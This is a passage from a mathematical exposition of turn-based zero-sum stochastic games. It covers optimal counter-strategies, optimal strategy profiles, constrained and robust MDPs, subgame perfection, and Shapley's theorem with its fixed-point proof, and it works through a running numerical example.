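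The argument also extends the earlier formula for the difference between two profiles to strategies with memory. Any such strategy costs V₀ plus the expected discounted sum of the modified costs it incurs. Against "gamble", for example, always leaving costs 3.6 from state 1, and "stay" has a modified cost of 2.2. Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin on the first visit to state 1, stays on heads and leaves on tails, and leaves on every later visit. The cost from state 1 is then 3.6 + ½ × 2.2 = 4.7.

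Some strategies with memory do equally well. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* explains that a strategy remains optimal if it switches between tied actions over time or chooses among them at random. In the earlier case where gambling costs 3.5, player 2 can alternate between "hold" and "gamble" against "leave", or toss a coin at every visit, and still get (4, 6).

### Minimising a weighted sum

If an optimal counter-strategy exists, one can be found by minimising a single number over player 1's replies, the sum of the value vector's entries with any positive weight on each state. An optimal counter-strategy has the lowest value in every entry, so another reply can match its weighted sum only by matching every entry. Every reply that minimises the sum is therefore an optimal counter-strategy.

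In the example with one shared choice, the best reply depends on the weights. With weight x on state 1 and 1 − x on state 2, the weighted cost is 2(1 − x) for "always L" and 2x for "always R". L is better if x is more than 1/2, and R is better if x is less than 1/2.

If some weights are zero, a reply can minimise the sum and still play badly in states it never reaches. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives three examples of the problems this causes, all for a player who maximises rewards instead of minimising costs.

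In the first example, the game always starts in one state, from which the player can move to s₁ or s₂. In s₁, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad state, and the game then stays there forever. In s₂, the good and bad actions are swapped. "Always take action 1" and "always take action 2" both reach the good state every time, so both are optimal from the start. But a player who tosses a coin between the two actions in every state reaches the bad state half the time. Strategies that are best from every state take the good action in both s₁ and s₂ and differ only in their first move, so any mix of them is also optimal.

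In the second example, the player earns something only by taking the right action in two states in a row. If the current strategy takes the wrong action in both, correcting just one leaves the value of the starting state unchanged. But some single correction always raises at least one entry of the value vector. Here, correcting the second state raises that state's value, even though the first state still does not lead there.

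The third example uses the linear programme with all the weight on the starting state. The player can move from there to a state worth 1 or to a state worth 1/2. With γ = 1/2, the optimal value at the start is 1/2, which the player gets by moving to the state worth 1. Since the state worth 1/2 has weight zero, the programme also has an optimal solution that overstates its value as 1. The two moves then look equally good, but a player who moves to the state worth 1/2 gets only 1/4. The linear programme therefore needs a positive weight on every state, even if the game always starts in the same one.

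### Side constraints

A side constraint can link the choices in different states, so that no strategy is best from every starting state. In a constrained Markov decision process, each action gives a reward and a second payoff called a utility, and the player maximises the expected total reward while keeping the expected total utility at or above a threshold. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example with two states, Left and Right, and a threshold of 0.

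| State | Action | Reward | Utility | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | stay | 0 | 0 | Left |
| Left | move | 1 | −1 | Right |
| Right | either | 1 | 1 | Right |

The player would like to move from Left to Right at once, but doing so lowers the utility. With γ = 1/4, moving immediately from Left gives a total utility of −2/3, while starting in Right gives 4/3. If the game always starts in Left, the player has to stay there forever. If it starts in Left with probability 2/3, the utility from starts in Right exactly offsets the loss, and the player can always move. If it starts in Left with probability 5/6, the best stationary strategy moves with probability 1/3 at each step. The best action in Left therefore depends on how likely the game was to start in Right, even though a player in Left has never been in Right.

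The same trouble can arise in the middle of a game. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, 2011) discusses an example by Moshe Haviv in which the optimal strategy from one state is no longer optimal from a later state. Chong changes the constraint along with the state, so that the later problem takes account of how the game got there. Limited resources cause a similar problem. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) considers an agent whose actions use up resources that the states do not record. The agent can't choose the best action in each state separately, because using a resource in one state affects what is possible in another.

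In practice, the player has to solve the problem again whenever the starting distribution changes. To avoid this, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, solve it for one starting distribution and use the solution of the dual linear programme to bound the best possible value for any other. This works because the starting distribution appears only in the dual's objective, so the old solution still satisfies the constraints. If the bound is close to what the old strategy achieves, there is little to gain from solving the problem again. In their experiments, this bound was tighter than the two alternatives.

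### Unknown probabilities shared between states

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* studies a player who does not know the transition probabilities and wants the best guarantee against an adversary who chooses them. If the adversary's choice in one state limits its choices in others, no single strategy may give the best guarantee for every starting distribution, even if the player can use memory.

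One example has two possible starting states, and only the first action counts. The adversary chooses a single number p between 0 and 1 that applies to both states. In the first state, the player's best action earns 1 − p on average. In the second, the player can either take 0 or gamble, which earns 2p − 1 on average.

If the game always starts in the second state, the player should not gamble, because the adversary would choose p = 0 and the player would lose 1. But suppose the game is equally likely to start in either state. A player who never gambles is guaranteed only 0, because the adversary chooses p = 1. A player who gambles with probability 1/2 earns ½ × (1 − p) + ½ × ½ × (2p − 1) = 1/4, whatever p is. The adversary wants a high p in the first state and a low p in the second, but it can't have both, and the player can exploit this.

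The notes also prove a converse for problems with at least two states and two actions. A deterministic strategy with the best guarantee from every start exists for all rewards and discount factors exactly when the adversary can choose transition probabilities separately for each state and action. This independence only has to hold once averages of the possible transition probabilities are also allowed. The converse requires allowing rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, such a strategy also always exists for some sets of transition probabilities where the adversary's choices are tied together.

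### Guarantees that need memory

The n-step argument relies on a fixed opponent and on γⁿ shrinking to zero. Without these conditions, a player restricted to stationary (memoryless) strategies may be unable to achieve the best guarantee. *Optimality in different strategy classes in zero-sum stochastic games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 2002) gives an example with simultaneous moves, where the players care about the average payoff per step. The maximising player can guarantee an average of 1, but not with a stationary strategy. One of this player's two actions is useful only as a threat. If the player uses it with a fixed positive probability, some reply keeps the average below 1. If the player never uses it, the opponent can hold the average at 0. Using it with probability 1/n at step n guarantees 1, because the action is then rare enough not to lower the average but frequent enough for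 the threat to work.

The splicing proof can also fail in undiscounted games. Suppose a player only wants to reach a target, and can go there directly from either of two states, A and B. One strategy goes from A to the target and from B to A, while another goes from B to the target and from A to B. Both always reach the target, so they are tied in both states. A splice that takes the second strategy's move in A and the first strategy's move in B alternates between A and B forever and never reaches the target. With discounting, the direct route is strictly better than the detour, so the splice would use the direct route from both states.

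With finitely many states, turn-based games of this kind still have positional strategies that are best from every start. With infinitely many states, they may not. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, study games in which one player, Maximizer, tries to reach a target and the other, Minimizer, tries to prevent it. They describe a game on the states c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, where c₀ is the target. In each state cᵢ, Maximizer chooses a probability q from the list 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Minimizer sees q and then has two options:

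- "down": Maximizer loses with probability q, and otherwise the game moves to cᵢ₋₁;
- "up": Maximizer wins with probability q, and otherwise the game moves to cᵢ₊₁.

From any given starting state, Maximizer has a memoryless strategy that wins with probability as close to 1/2 as desired, but no single memoryless strategy does this from every starting state.

Suppose a strategy without memory uses probability q(i) in cᵢ. If the sum of all the q(i) is finite, Minimizer always chooses "up", and Maximizer wins from cₓ with probability at most q(x) + q(x + 1) + …. If the sum is infinite, Minimizer always chooses "down", and Maximizer wins only by surviving every step down to c₀, which has probability (1 − q(1))(1 − q(2)) … (1 − q(x)). In both cases, the probability of winning shrinks to zero as x grows, although Maximizer could win with probability close to 1/2 from states that far from the target.

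Kiefer and colleagues prove that one bit of memory is enough to fix this in every game of this kind where each player has finitely many actions in each state. For any ε > 0, Maximizer has a one-bit strategy that comes within ε of the best possible guarantee from every starting state. The proof goes through the starting states one at a time and settles Maximizer's choices on finitely many states in each round. The bit works like a second copy of every state, so choices made for one starting state don't spoil the chances of another. The loss in round i is at most ε/2ⁱ, so the total loss is at most ε.

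This failure requires an opponent who has choices. If Minimizer never has a choice, the game is a Markov decision process. Kiefer and colleagues cite a 1969 theorem by Donald Ornstein that, for any ε > 0, one positional strategy in such a process comes within ε of the best possible from every starting state, even when there are infinitely many states.

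## Optimal strategy profiles

An optimal counter-strategy is optimal against one particular opponent strategy. In the running example, player 2 should gamble against "stay" and hold against "leave", so player 2's best choice depends on what player 1 does. Hansen and colleagues define an optimal strategy profile as a profile (π₁, π₂) in which each strategy is an optimal counter-strategy against the other.

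Written out, this is a chain of vector inequalities that has to hold for every strategy π₁′ of player 1 and every strategy π₂′ of player 2:

v(π₁, π₂′) ≤ v(π₁, π₂) ≤ v(π₁′, π₂).

The left-hand inequality means that player 2 cannot raise the cost from any starting state by changing only their own strategy, and the right-hand inequality means that player 1 cannot lower it in the same way. *Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2016) uses the same chain for a wider class of games, where the players may rank outcomes in ways that an expected cost cannot represent.

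In the earlier table of value vectors, rows are player 1's strategies and columns are player 2's. An optimal profile has the smallest vector in its column and the largest in its row. Only (leave, hold) qualifies, since its vector (4, 6) is smaller than (8, 6), the other vector in its column, and larger than (3.6, 5.2), the other in its row. At (stay, hold), either player could do better by switching strategies. Only player 1 could at (stay, gamble), and only player 2 could at (leave, gamble).

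Together, the two players' modified-cost tests imply that a profile is optimal if and only if none of player 1's actions has a negative modified cost and none of player 2's has a positive one. Under the profile (leave, hold), player 1's action "stay" has modified cost 2 and player 2's action "gamble" has modified cost −0.5, so the profile is optimal.

Optimal strategy profiles have other names. Jia and colleagues call the whole profile an "equilibrium strategy", and game theorists in general would call it a Nash equilibrium that holds from every starting state. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* uses "Markov perfect equilibrium" for the corresponding notion in games where all players move simultaneously.

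### Best replies that never meet

Every strategy of either player has an optimal counter-strategy, as the splicing argument showed. This does not yet give a pair of strategies that answer each other. The standard example is matching pennies, a game outside the turn-based class. Two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the sides match and pays 1 if they differ. These are player 1's costs:

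| | player 2 shows heads | player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **player 1 shows heads** | −1 | 1 |
| **player 1 shows tails** | 1 | −1 |

In this game, every pure strategy, meaning one without randomness, has a best reply. Player 1 should copy player 2, and player 2 should do the opposite of player 1. If both show heads, player 2 would switch to tails, player 1 would follow, player 2 would go back to heads, and player 1 would follow again, returning both to heads. So no pair of pure strategies is stable, as Apt and Simon (2022) also point out in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*.

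In the running example, the same procedure stops at (leave, hold). From (stay, hold), player 2 switches to gambling, player 1 responds by leaving, and player 2 returns to holding, after which neither player can improve by switching. By Shapley's theorem, every turn-based stochastic game has at least one such profile, and the results below assume this.

One way to give matching pennies a pure equilibrium is to let the players move in turn. In Apt and Simon's version, player 1 shows a coin first, and player 2 can choose one answer to heads and another to tails. Player 2's best strategy is always to show the opposite side, so player 1 loses 1 with either choice. The game then has two pure equilibria, one where player 1 shows heads and one where player 1 shows tails.

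The other repair keeps the simultaneous moves and lets the players randomise. If either player shows heads with probability 1/2, the expected cost is 0 whatever the other does, so when both do this, neither can gain by changing. This is the only optimal strategy for each player.

### Why all optimal profiles share one value vector

A game can have several optimal profiles, but they all have the same value vector. If gambling costs 3.5 instead of 3 in the running example, (leave, hold) and (leave, gamble) are both optimal, and both have the value vector (4, 6).

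Let π = (π₁, π₂) and σ = (σ₁, σ₂) be two optimal profiles. The proof compares them using (σ₁, π₂) and (π₁, σ₂), which each combine one player's strategy from π with the other's from σ.

1. vπ ≤ v(σ₁, π₂), because π₁ is player 1's best reply to π₂, so replacing it with σ₁ cannot lower the cost.
2. v(σ₁, π₂) ≤ vσ, because σ₂ is player 2's best reply to σ₁, so π₂ cannot produce a higher cost against σ₁.
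3. vσ ≤ v(π₁, σ₂), because σ₁ is player 1's best reply to σ₂.
4. v(π₁, σ₂) ≤ vπ, because π₂ is player 2's best reply to π₁.

The four inequalities start and end at vπ, so all four vectors are equal. In particular, vπ = vσ. Every optimal profile therefore has the same value vector, called the game value and written v*. In the running example, v* = (4, 6).

The proof also shows that the mixed pairs (σ₁, π₂) and (π₁, σ₂) have value vector v*, and it follows that they are optimal too. For (σ₁, π₂), if player 1 switches to any other strategy ρ₁, the new value vector v(ρ₁, π₂) is at least vπ = v(σ₁, π₂), because π₁ is a best reply to π₂. If player 2 switches to any ρ₂, then v(σ₁, ρ₂) is at most vσ = v(σ₁, π₂), because σ₂ is a best reply to σ₁. So neither player can gain by switching. The same argument works for (π₁, σ₂).

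Gimbert and Zielonka call this interchange an elementary exercise, and *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games* (2021) works through it for turn-based games with very general preferences. Because of this interchange, it makes sense to call a single strategy optimal. A strategy is optimal if it belongs to some optimal profile, and it then forms an optimal profile with any optimal strategy of the other player.

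Two players can each pick any optimal strategy without coordinating their choices. This is special to games of pure conflict. *Strictly Competitive Games* contrasts them with Battle of the Sexes, where a couple wants to spend the evening together but one prefers football and the other ballet. Going to football together and going to ballet together are both equilibria, but if each partner picks a strategy from a different one, they spend the evening apart.

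### The best possible guarantee

A second common definition of an optimal strategy does not refer to the opponent's strategy. A player who cannot predict the opponent might look for the strategy with the best guarantee. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Zero Sum Games*, interpret this choice in two ways. The player may be a pessimist who always expects the worst, or may reason strategically and expect the opponent to find the best response.

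Write G(π₁) and G(π₂) for the guarantees of π₁ and π₂, the value vectors they give against an optimal reply. Player 1 wants G(π₁) to be low and player 2 wants G(π₂) to be high. Whatever the two strategies are,

G(π₂) ≤ v(π₁, π₂) ≤ G(π₁),

because player 1 can do no better against π₂ than G(π₂), and player 2 can do no better against π₁ than G(π₁).

Hansen and colleagues treat the guarantee as the proper definition of an optimal strategy in a zero-sum game. They credit Shapley with showing that this definition is satisfied by the same strategy pairs as mutual best replies, and they use mutual best replies as their definition "for brevity". The equivalence takes two steps to prove.

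Suppose first that π is optimal. Since π₂ is a best reply to π₁, the guarantee G(π₁) is vπ. Any other strategy π₁′ has a guarantee of at least v(π₁′, π₂), because player 2 could reply with π₂. In turn, v(π₁′, π₂) is at least vπ, because π₁ is a best reply to π₂. So no strategy of player 1 has a lower guarantee than π₁ in any state. The same reasoning, with the inequalities reversed, shows that π₂ has player 2's best guarantee, which is also vπ.

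Suppose that π₁ and π₂ are strategies with the best guarantees, chosen separately. Some optimal profile exists, and by the previous step its two strategies also have the best guarantees, both equal to v*. Hence G(π₁) = G(π₂) = v*, and the inequality above becomes v* ≤ v(π₁, π₂) ≤ v*. So v(π₁, π₂) = G(π₁) = G(π₂), which means that π₁ and π₂ are optimal counter-strategies against each other.

In the running example, "stay" guarantees player 1 (8, 20/3) and "leave" guarantees player 1 (4, 6). "Hold" guarantees player 2 (4, 6), so (4, 6) is the best guarantee for both players.

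This second step fails if no optimal profile exists. In matching pennies without randomness, each player can guarantee losing no more than 1, and every pure strategy achieves this. All four strategy pairs therefore consist of strategies with the best pure guarantee, but none is a pair of mutual best replies. The two guarantees leave a gap between −1 and 1 for player 1's payoff. *Strictly Competitive Games* proves that a finite game of this kind has an equilibrium exactly when there is no gap.

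The guarantee also holds against opponents who use memory or randomness, since some positional reply to a fixed positional strategy does at least as well as any reply that uses them. Player 1 can therefore announce an optimal strategy in advance, and no opponent can make the expected cost from state i exceed v*(i).

If the rules forbid player 1 to use one of their actions, v* cannot fall, a result that Osborne and Rubinstein set as an exercise. It holds because player 1 has fewer strategies to choose from, and each remaining one has the same guarantee as before. In the running example, forbidding "leave" raises v* from (4, 6) to (8, 20/3). In games that are not zero-sum, however, a player can benefit from losing an option.

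### A profile is optimal exactly when its value is v*

By the exchange argument, every optimal profile has the value vector v*. Conversely, in a turn-based game, any profile with the value vector v* is optimal.

A profile π with vπ = v* is optimal because the modified cost of an action depends on a profile only through its value vector. Any optimal profile σ also has the value vector v*, so every action has the same modified cost under π as under σ. Since σ passes the test for optimality, π does too.

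This is not true of matrix games, where the players choose once and simultaneously. An exercise in Runestone Academy's *Equilibrium Points*, part of an open textbook, asks for a matrix in which two outcomes have the same payoff and only one of them is an equilibrium. Here is one, with player 1's costs:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **up** | 0 | −1 |
| **down** | 1 | 0 |

The pair (up, left) is an equilibrium with cost 0. The pair (down, right) also has cost 0, but only because the two players' mistakes cancel. It is not an equilibrium, since player 1 would rather go up and player 2 would rather go left.

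Mistakes can cancel in a turn-based game too, but only from some starting states. Suppose gambling costs 2.5 in the running example. The optimal profile is still (leave, hold), with v* = (4, 6), and "gamble" now has modified cost −1 under that profile. The profile (stay, gamble) has the value vector (8, 6). From state 2 it gives the optimal value, 6, although player 1 should leave and player 2 should hold. From state 1 it gives 8 instead of 4, so player 1's mistake is visible there.

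Mistakes cannot cancel for every starting state at once. Let r be the vector of modified costs, under an optimal profile, of the actions that π uses. The earlier formula for the difference between two profiles gives vπ − v* = (I − γPπ)⁻¹ r. If the left-hand side is zero, then r is zero, so every action that π uses has modified cost zero. In the example, r is (2, −1) for (stay, gamble), and its two entries cancel only in the second entry of the product.

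This also gives all the optimal profiles. As with optimal counter-strategies, they are exactly the profiles that use only actions with modified cost 0, with modified costs now computed at v*. Their number is therefore the product, over all states, of the number of such actions in each state. With gambling at 3.5, state 1 has one such action and state 2 has two, so there are two optimal profiles.

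### Replies to an optimal strategy

The best reply to an arbitrary opponent strategy may have a poor guarantee, as "gamble" does. But if the opponent's strategy is optimal, the best reply is also optimal.

Let (σ₁, σ₂) be an optimal profile and let ρ₁ be any optimal counter-strategy against σ₂. Since σ₁ is also an optimal counter-strategy against σ₂, and all such counter-strategies give the same value vector, v(ρ₁, σ₂) = v(σ₁, σ₂) = v*. Any profile with value vector v* is optimal, so ρ₁ is an optimal strategy.

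Jia and colleagues state nearly the same fact as a theorem. Restated for a player 1 who minimises, the theorem is that if player 2 answers π₁ with an optimal counter-strategy π₂, the value vector is at least v*, with equality if and only if (π₁, π₂) is an optimal profile. So, given an optimal strategy for one player, solving a Markov decision process gives an optimal strategy for the other.

Matching pennies, where the players move simultaneously, shows that this depends on moving in turn. If player 2 uses the optimal even mixture, player 1 pays 0 in expectation whatever they show, so always showing heads is a best reply to an optimal strategy. But it is not itself optimal, because player 2 can always show tails, and player 1 then pays 1.

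In matching pennies, the value of tails to player 2 depends on what player 1 shows at the same time. If player 1 switches from the even mixture to heads, the expected cost against player 2's current strategy stays at 0, but tails becomes a winning move for player 2. In a turn-based game, by contrast, player 2's action a is worth c(a) + γ p(a)·v, which does not involve a simultaneous choice by player 1. A switch by player 1 can change this quantity only by changing the value vector v, so if v stays at v*, the switch cannot give player 2 a new profitable action.

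### An equilibrium from one state only

All of these results require the inequalities to hold from every starting state. To see what happens otherwise, suppose "leave" costs 6 instead of 1 in the running example, with everything else unchanged, so that gambling costs 3 again. Leaving from state 1 is now worth 6 + ½ × 6 = 9 if player 2 holds. Solving the two equations for (leave, gamble) gives 9.6 and 7.2.

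| | player 2 holds | player 2 gambles |
|---|---|---|
| **player 1 stays** | (8, 6) | (8, 20/3) |
| **player 1 leaves** | (9, 6) | (9.6, 7.2) |

Suppose the game starts in state 1, so only the first entries matter. Player 1 pays 8 by staying and at least 9 by leaving. If player 1 stays, the game never reaches state 2, so player 2's choice there has no effect. Both (stay, hold) and (stay, gamble) are therefore equilibria from state 1.

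The profile (stay, hold) is not an equilibrium, because player 2 can raise the cost of starting in state 2 from 6 to 20/3 by gambling. The only optimal profile is (stay, gamble), with v* = (8, 20/3). The modified costs of its unused actions, 4/3 for "leave" and −1/3 for "hold", confirm this.

An equilibrium from one state still gives the correct value for that state. If π is an equilibrium from state i and σ is an optimal profile, the four inequalities of the exchange argument hold for entry i, so vπ(i) = v*(i). The values π gives for other states can be wrong. In the example, (stay, hold) gives the correct value of 8 in state 1 but understates the value of state 2.

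We can rule out such profiles by choosing the starting state at random, with a positive probability for each state. By the weighted-sum argument, a reply with the best average over starting states is then best from every state. The equilibria of the game with a random start are therefore exactly the optimal profiles. If both states are equally likely, (stay, hold) has an average cost of 7. Player 2 can raise this to 22/3 by gambling, so the profile is no longer an equilibrium.

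In games that are not zero-sum, a single profile of this kind may not exist. *A four-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria in pure stationary strategies* (2014) describes a game that has an equilibrium from each of two starting positions, but no single profile that is an equilibrium from both.

### Subgame perfection

Player 2 loses nothing by planning to hold in state 2 as long as player 1 stays in state 1, because the plan is then never used. But if player 1 leaves once by accident and then resumes the strategy of staying, the game is in state 2 and player 2 collects 6 instead of 20/3.

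Economists found the same problem in ordinary game trees. Apt and Simon give a turn-based variant of matching pennies with three equilibria. In one of them, player 1 shows heads, and player 2 plans to answer tails with tails, although answering with heads would be better for player 2. Player 2 would not want to carry out this threat, and it works only if player 1 believes it. To exclude such equilibria, Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form an equilibrium from every position in the tree, even those the players never reach.

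Subgame perfection also applies to turn-based stochastic games, with histories of play in place of positions in a tree, although these games have no end from which to work backwards. Every optimal profile of positional strategies is subgame perfect. After any history the game is in some state i, and both players continue with the same strategies they would use if the game had started there. The costs already incurred are fixed, and the remaining costs are those of a new game from i, all multiplied by the same power of γ. Since the profile is an equilibrium from every state, neither player can gain by changing strategy after any history. *On Nash-solvability of finite n-person deterministic graphical games; Catch 22* (2021) uses "uniform" for an equilibrium from every initial position and notes that the literature often calls it subgame perfect.

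A strategy with memory can be optimal from every starting state without being subgame perfect. *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games* defines a subgame perfect strategy as one that reacts optimally to every history, even one that only a badly playing opponent would produce, and notes that an optimal strategy may not fully exploit such an opponent. With the original costs, where leaving costs 1, suppose player 2 holds until player 1 has stayed once and gambles at every visit from then on. This strategy still guarantees player 2 (4, 6). If player 1 stays once to provoke the gambling, player 1 pays 4 + ½ × 3.6 = 5.8 from state 1, which is worse than paying 4 by leaving at once. But if player 1 has stayed once and then leaves, player 2 gets 5.2 from state 2, where holding would have given 6.

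A best reply to an optimal strategy may also fail to be optimal when strategies can use memory. Let player 1 use the strategy "leave, but if player 2 ever gambles, stay from then on". Against "hold", which is optimal, player 2 never gambles and the value vector is (4, 6), the same as v*. So player 1's strategy is a best reply from both starting states. It is not optimal, because if player 2 gambles, player 1 stays forever and incurs a cost of 4 at each visit to state 1, and the total cost starting from state 2 rises from 6 to 20/3. The value vector has entries only for starting states, not for histories, so it does not show what a strategy with memory would do after a gamble that never takes place.

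## Shapley's theorem and its proof

The results about optimal strategy profiles assumed that every turn-based stochastic game has such a profile. Shapley proved this in 1953 as part of a more general theorem, which later authors usually state in a different form.

### The theorem of 1953 and its later forms

Shapley's paper covers simultaneous-move games with finitely many states and actions, in which every pair of choices has a positive probability of ending the game. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* describes this condition as Shapley's requirement that play end with probability 1.

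Kalogiannis, whose notes follow the paper's argument, gives two theorems.

- The values of the game from its different starting states are the unique solution of a system of equations, one for each state. Each equation sets the value of a state equal to the value of a one-shot game, in which the players choose once and then settle the rest of the game at the value of the next state.
- A player who uses the same optimal strategy of the one-shot game at every visit to a state plays the whole game optimally, whatever the starting state.

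The strategies in the second theorem are stationary, but they may randomise.

Later authors mostly replaced the chance of stopping with an equivalent discount factor. Federgruen (1980) writes in *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games* that the discounted result goes "essentially back to Shapley". Solan and Vieille summarise Shapley's paper as a proof that the model has a stationary equilibrium, although its two theorems concern values and optimal strategies. The two descriptions are equivalent in a zero-sum game, because the optimal strategies are the ones that form equilibria.

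In Hansen and colleagues' version of the theorem for turn-based games, every game has an optimal strategy profile, and any two optimal strategy profiles have the same value vector. This version covers fewer games than Shapley's, but its profiles consist of positional strategies, which need no randomness.

Hansen and colleagues also point out that Shapley introduced his games slightly before Richard Bellman introduced Markov decision processes. Shapley's two-player theorem includes these processes as the one-player case.

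### The operator T

In a matrix game, player 1 picks a row of a table while player 2 picks a column, and player 1 pays the entry where the two meet. John von Neumann proved that every finite matrix game has a value if the players may randomise. Player 1 has a strategy that keeps the expected cost at or below the value whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has a strategy that keeps it at or above the value whatever player 1 does. For example, the value of matching pennies is 0.

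Let v be any guess at the value vector of a stochastic game. Each state then has a matrix game, whose entry for each pair of choices is the cost of that pair plus γ times the expected value of the next state according to v. The Shapley operator T replaces the guess for each state with the value of its matrix game. Raghavan imagines that God promises to take over for each player after the first move, so each player need only consider one choice and what God can get for them afterwards.

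In a turn-based game, only one player has a choice in each state, so each table has a single row or a single column. Its value is just the smallest or largest entry:

(Tv)(i) = min [c(a) + γ p(a)·v] over all actions a in state i, if player 1 controls i,

(Tv)(i) = max [c(a) + γ p(a)·v] over all actions a in state i, if player 2 controls i.

This is the optimality equation for a reply to a fixed opponent, except that both players now choose. In the running example,

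(Tv)(1) = min [4 + ½v(1), 1 + ½v(2)],

(Tv)(2) = max [3 + ½v(2), 3 + ¼v(1) + ¼v(2)].

Applying T to the guess (0, 0) gives (1, 3), the value vector of a game that lasts one step. Applying T to (1, 3) gives (2.5, 4.5), the value vector of the two-step game. Applying T to the zero vector k times gives the value vector of the game that stops after k steps. Sorin notes in *Discounted Stochastic Games* that players in such a game need to know only the current state to play optimally at each step. Their choice may depend on how many steps remain, so these strategies are Markov but not necessarily stationary.

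The infinite game always has infinitely many steps left, so its value vector should be a fixed point of T, meaning that applying T leaves it unchanged. The proof shows that T has exactly one fixed point.

### Why T brings guesses closer together

For two vectors u and w, let ‖u − w‖ be the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries. The main step in the proof is the inequality

‖Tu − Tw‖ ≤ γ‖u − w‖.

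Take a state i that player 1 controls, and suppose that (Tu)(i) is at least (Tw)(i). Let b be an action that attains the minimum for w. It may not be the best action for u, so (Tu)(i) is at most c(b) + γ p(b)·u. Therefore

(Tu)(i) − (Tw)(i) ≤ [c(b) + γ p(b)·u] − [c(b) + γ p(b)·w] = γ p(b)·(u − w).

The cost of b cancels, leaving γ times an average of the entries of u − w. An average is never larger than the largest entry, so the difference is at most γ‖u − w‖. If (Tw)(i) is larger than (Tu)(i), we exchange u and w. In a state that player 2 controls, the same argument uses an action that attains the maximum for whichever vector gives the larger result.

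For example, the largest difference between corresponding entries of the vectors (0, 0) and (8, 20/3) is 8. T maps them to (1, 3) and (13/3, 20/3), whose largest difference is 11/3. This is less than 4, half the original difference, even though the two vectors lead to different choices. With the second vector, player 2 strictly prefers gambling.

When both players choose at once, we need the corresponding inequality for matrix games. If A and B are two tables of the same size, their values differ by at most the largest difference between corresponding entries. To prove this, Federgruen has player 1 use an optimal strategy for B and player 2 an optimal strategy for A. The expected cost is then at least the value of A if the table is A, and at most the value of B if the table is B. The value of A therefore exceeds the value of B by no more than the difference between the two expected costs,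 which is an average of differences between corresponding entries. Exchanging A and B gives the same bound in the other direction.

The tables for guesses u and w have the same immediate costs, so their entries differ by at most γ‖u − w‖. In the 1953 version, the probabilities of moving to another state add up to at most 1 − s, where s is the smallest stopping probability, so Kalogiannis obtains the factor 1 − s instead of γ.

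Sorin derives the same result from two properties of T. Raising entries of a guess u never lowers any entry of Tu, and adding a constant t to every entry of u adds γt to every entry of Tu. If ‖u − w‖ = d, then u is at most w with d added to every entry, so Tu is at most Tw with γd added to every entry. The same holds with u and w exchanged, so ‖Tu − Tw‖ ≤ γd.

This step depends on the theorem's assumptions. Discounting, or a positive chance of stopping, makes the factor smaller than 1. The game must be zero-sum so that one number can describe both players' prospects in each state. Because there are finitely many actions, von Neumann's theorem applies, and in a turn-based game some action attains the minimum or maximum.

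### Exactly one fixed point

Applying T repeatedly to any vector u gives the sequence u, Tu, T²u, and so on. If u and Tu differ by d, then Tu and T²u differ by at most γd, T²u and T³u by at most γ²d, and so on. The changes after step k add up to at most γᵏd + γᵏ⁺¹d + … = γᵏd/(1 − γ). This bound shrinks to zero as k grows, so the vectors approach a limit v*.

The limit v* is a fixed point of T. If a vector in the sequence is close to v*, then the next vector is even closer to Tv*, because T brings vectors closer together. The sequence therefore converges to both v* and Tv*, so the two are equal.

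The fixed point v* is unique. If w is also a fixed point and differs from v* by d, then applying T leaves their difference at d. But applying T also makes the difference at most γd, so d ≤ γd. Since γ is less than 1, d must be 0.

This is the Banach fixed-point theorem applied to the operator T. Its proof works for any starting vector, so the iteration converges to v* even from a bad guess, though it takes longer.

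### Reading the strategies off the fixed point

In each state, let the player in control choose an action that attains the minimum or maximum in Tv*. If several actions do so, any of them will work. These choices form a positional profile π = (π₁, π₂), and since Tv* = v*, they satisfy

v* = cπ + γPπv*.

The value vector vπ is the only solution of this equation, so vπ = v*. In the running example, v* = (4, 6). Player 1 compares 4 + ½ × 4 = 6 for "stay" with 1 + ½ × 6 = 4 for "leave", and chooses "leave". Player 2 compares 6 for "hold" with 5.5 for "gamble", and chooses "hold".

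Hansen and colleagues complete the proof with the modified-cost test. Since π₁ attains every minimum and π₂ attains every maximum, no action of player 1 has a negative modified cost under π and no action of player 2 has a positive one. Therefore, π is optimal.

A profile σ is optimal exactly when Tvσ = vσ, because its modified costs have the right signs exactly when its values attain all the minima and maxima. T has only one fixed point, so every optimal profile has the value vector v*. This is a second proof, after the exchange argument, that optimal profiles share a value vector.

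Hansen and colleagues describe their proof as Shapley's original one, but the proof in Kalogiannis's notes ends differently. It directly establishes what each player can guarantee against any opponent, including one who uses memory and randomness, rather than comparing π with other positional profiles.

The proof applies the earlier n-step argument to v*. If player 1 uses π₁, then at each step, whatever player 2 does, the expected value of the step's cost plus γ times v* of the next state is at most v* of the current state. Summing these inequalities over the steps, as before, shows that player 1's expected discounted cost from state i is at most v*(i).

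The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that π₂ guarantees player 2 at least v*(i).

Sorin proves a version for players who make small mistakes. Suppose that, in each state, player 1's action comes within ε of the minimum in Tv*. Then player 1 pays at most ε/(1 − γ) more than v*(i), since each mistake adds at most ε and discounting keeps the sum finite. The corresponding result holds for player 2. In the running example, "gamble" is 0.5 worse than "hold" at v*, so it guarantees player 2 at least 6 − 0.5/(1 − ½) = 5 from state 2, where its actual guarantee is 5.2.

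### Why turn-taking removes the need to randomise

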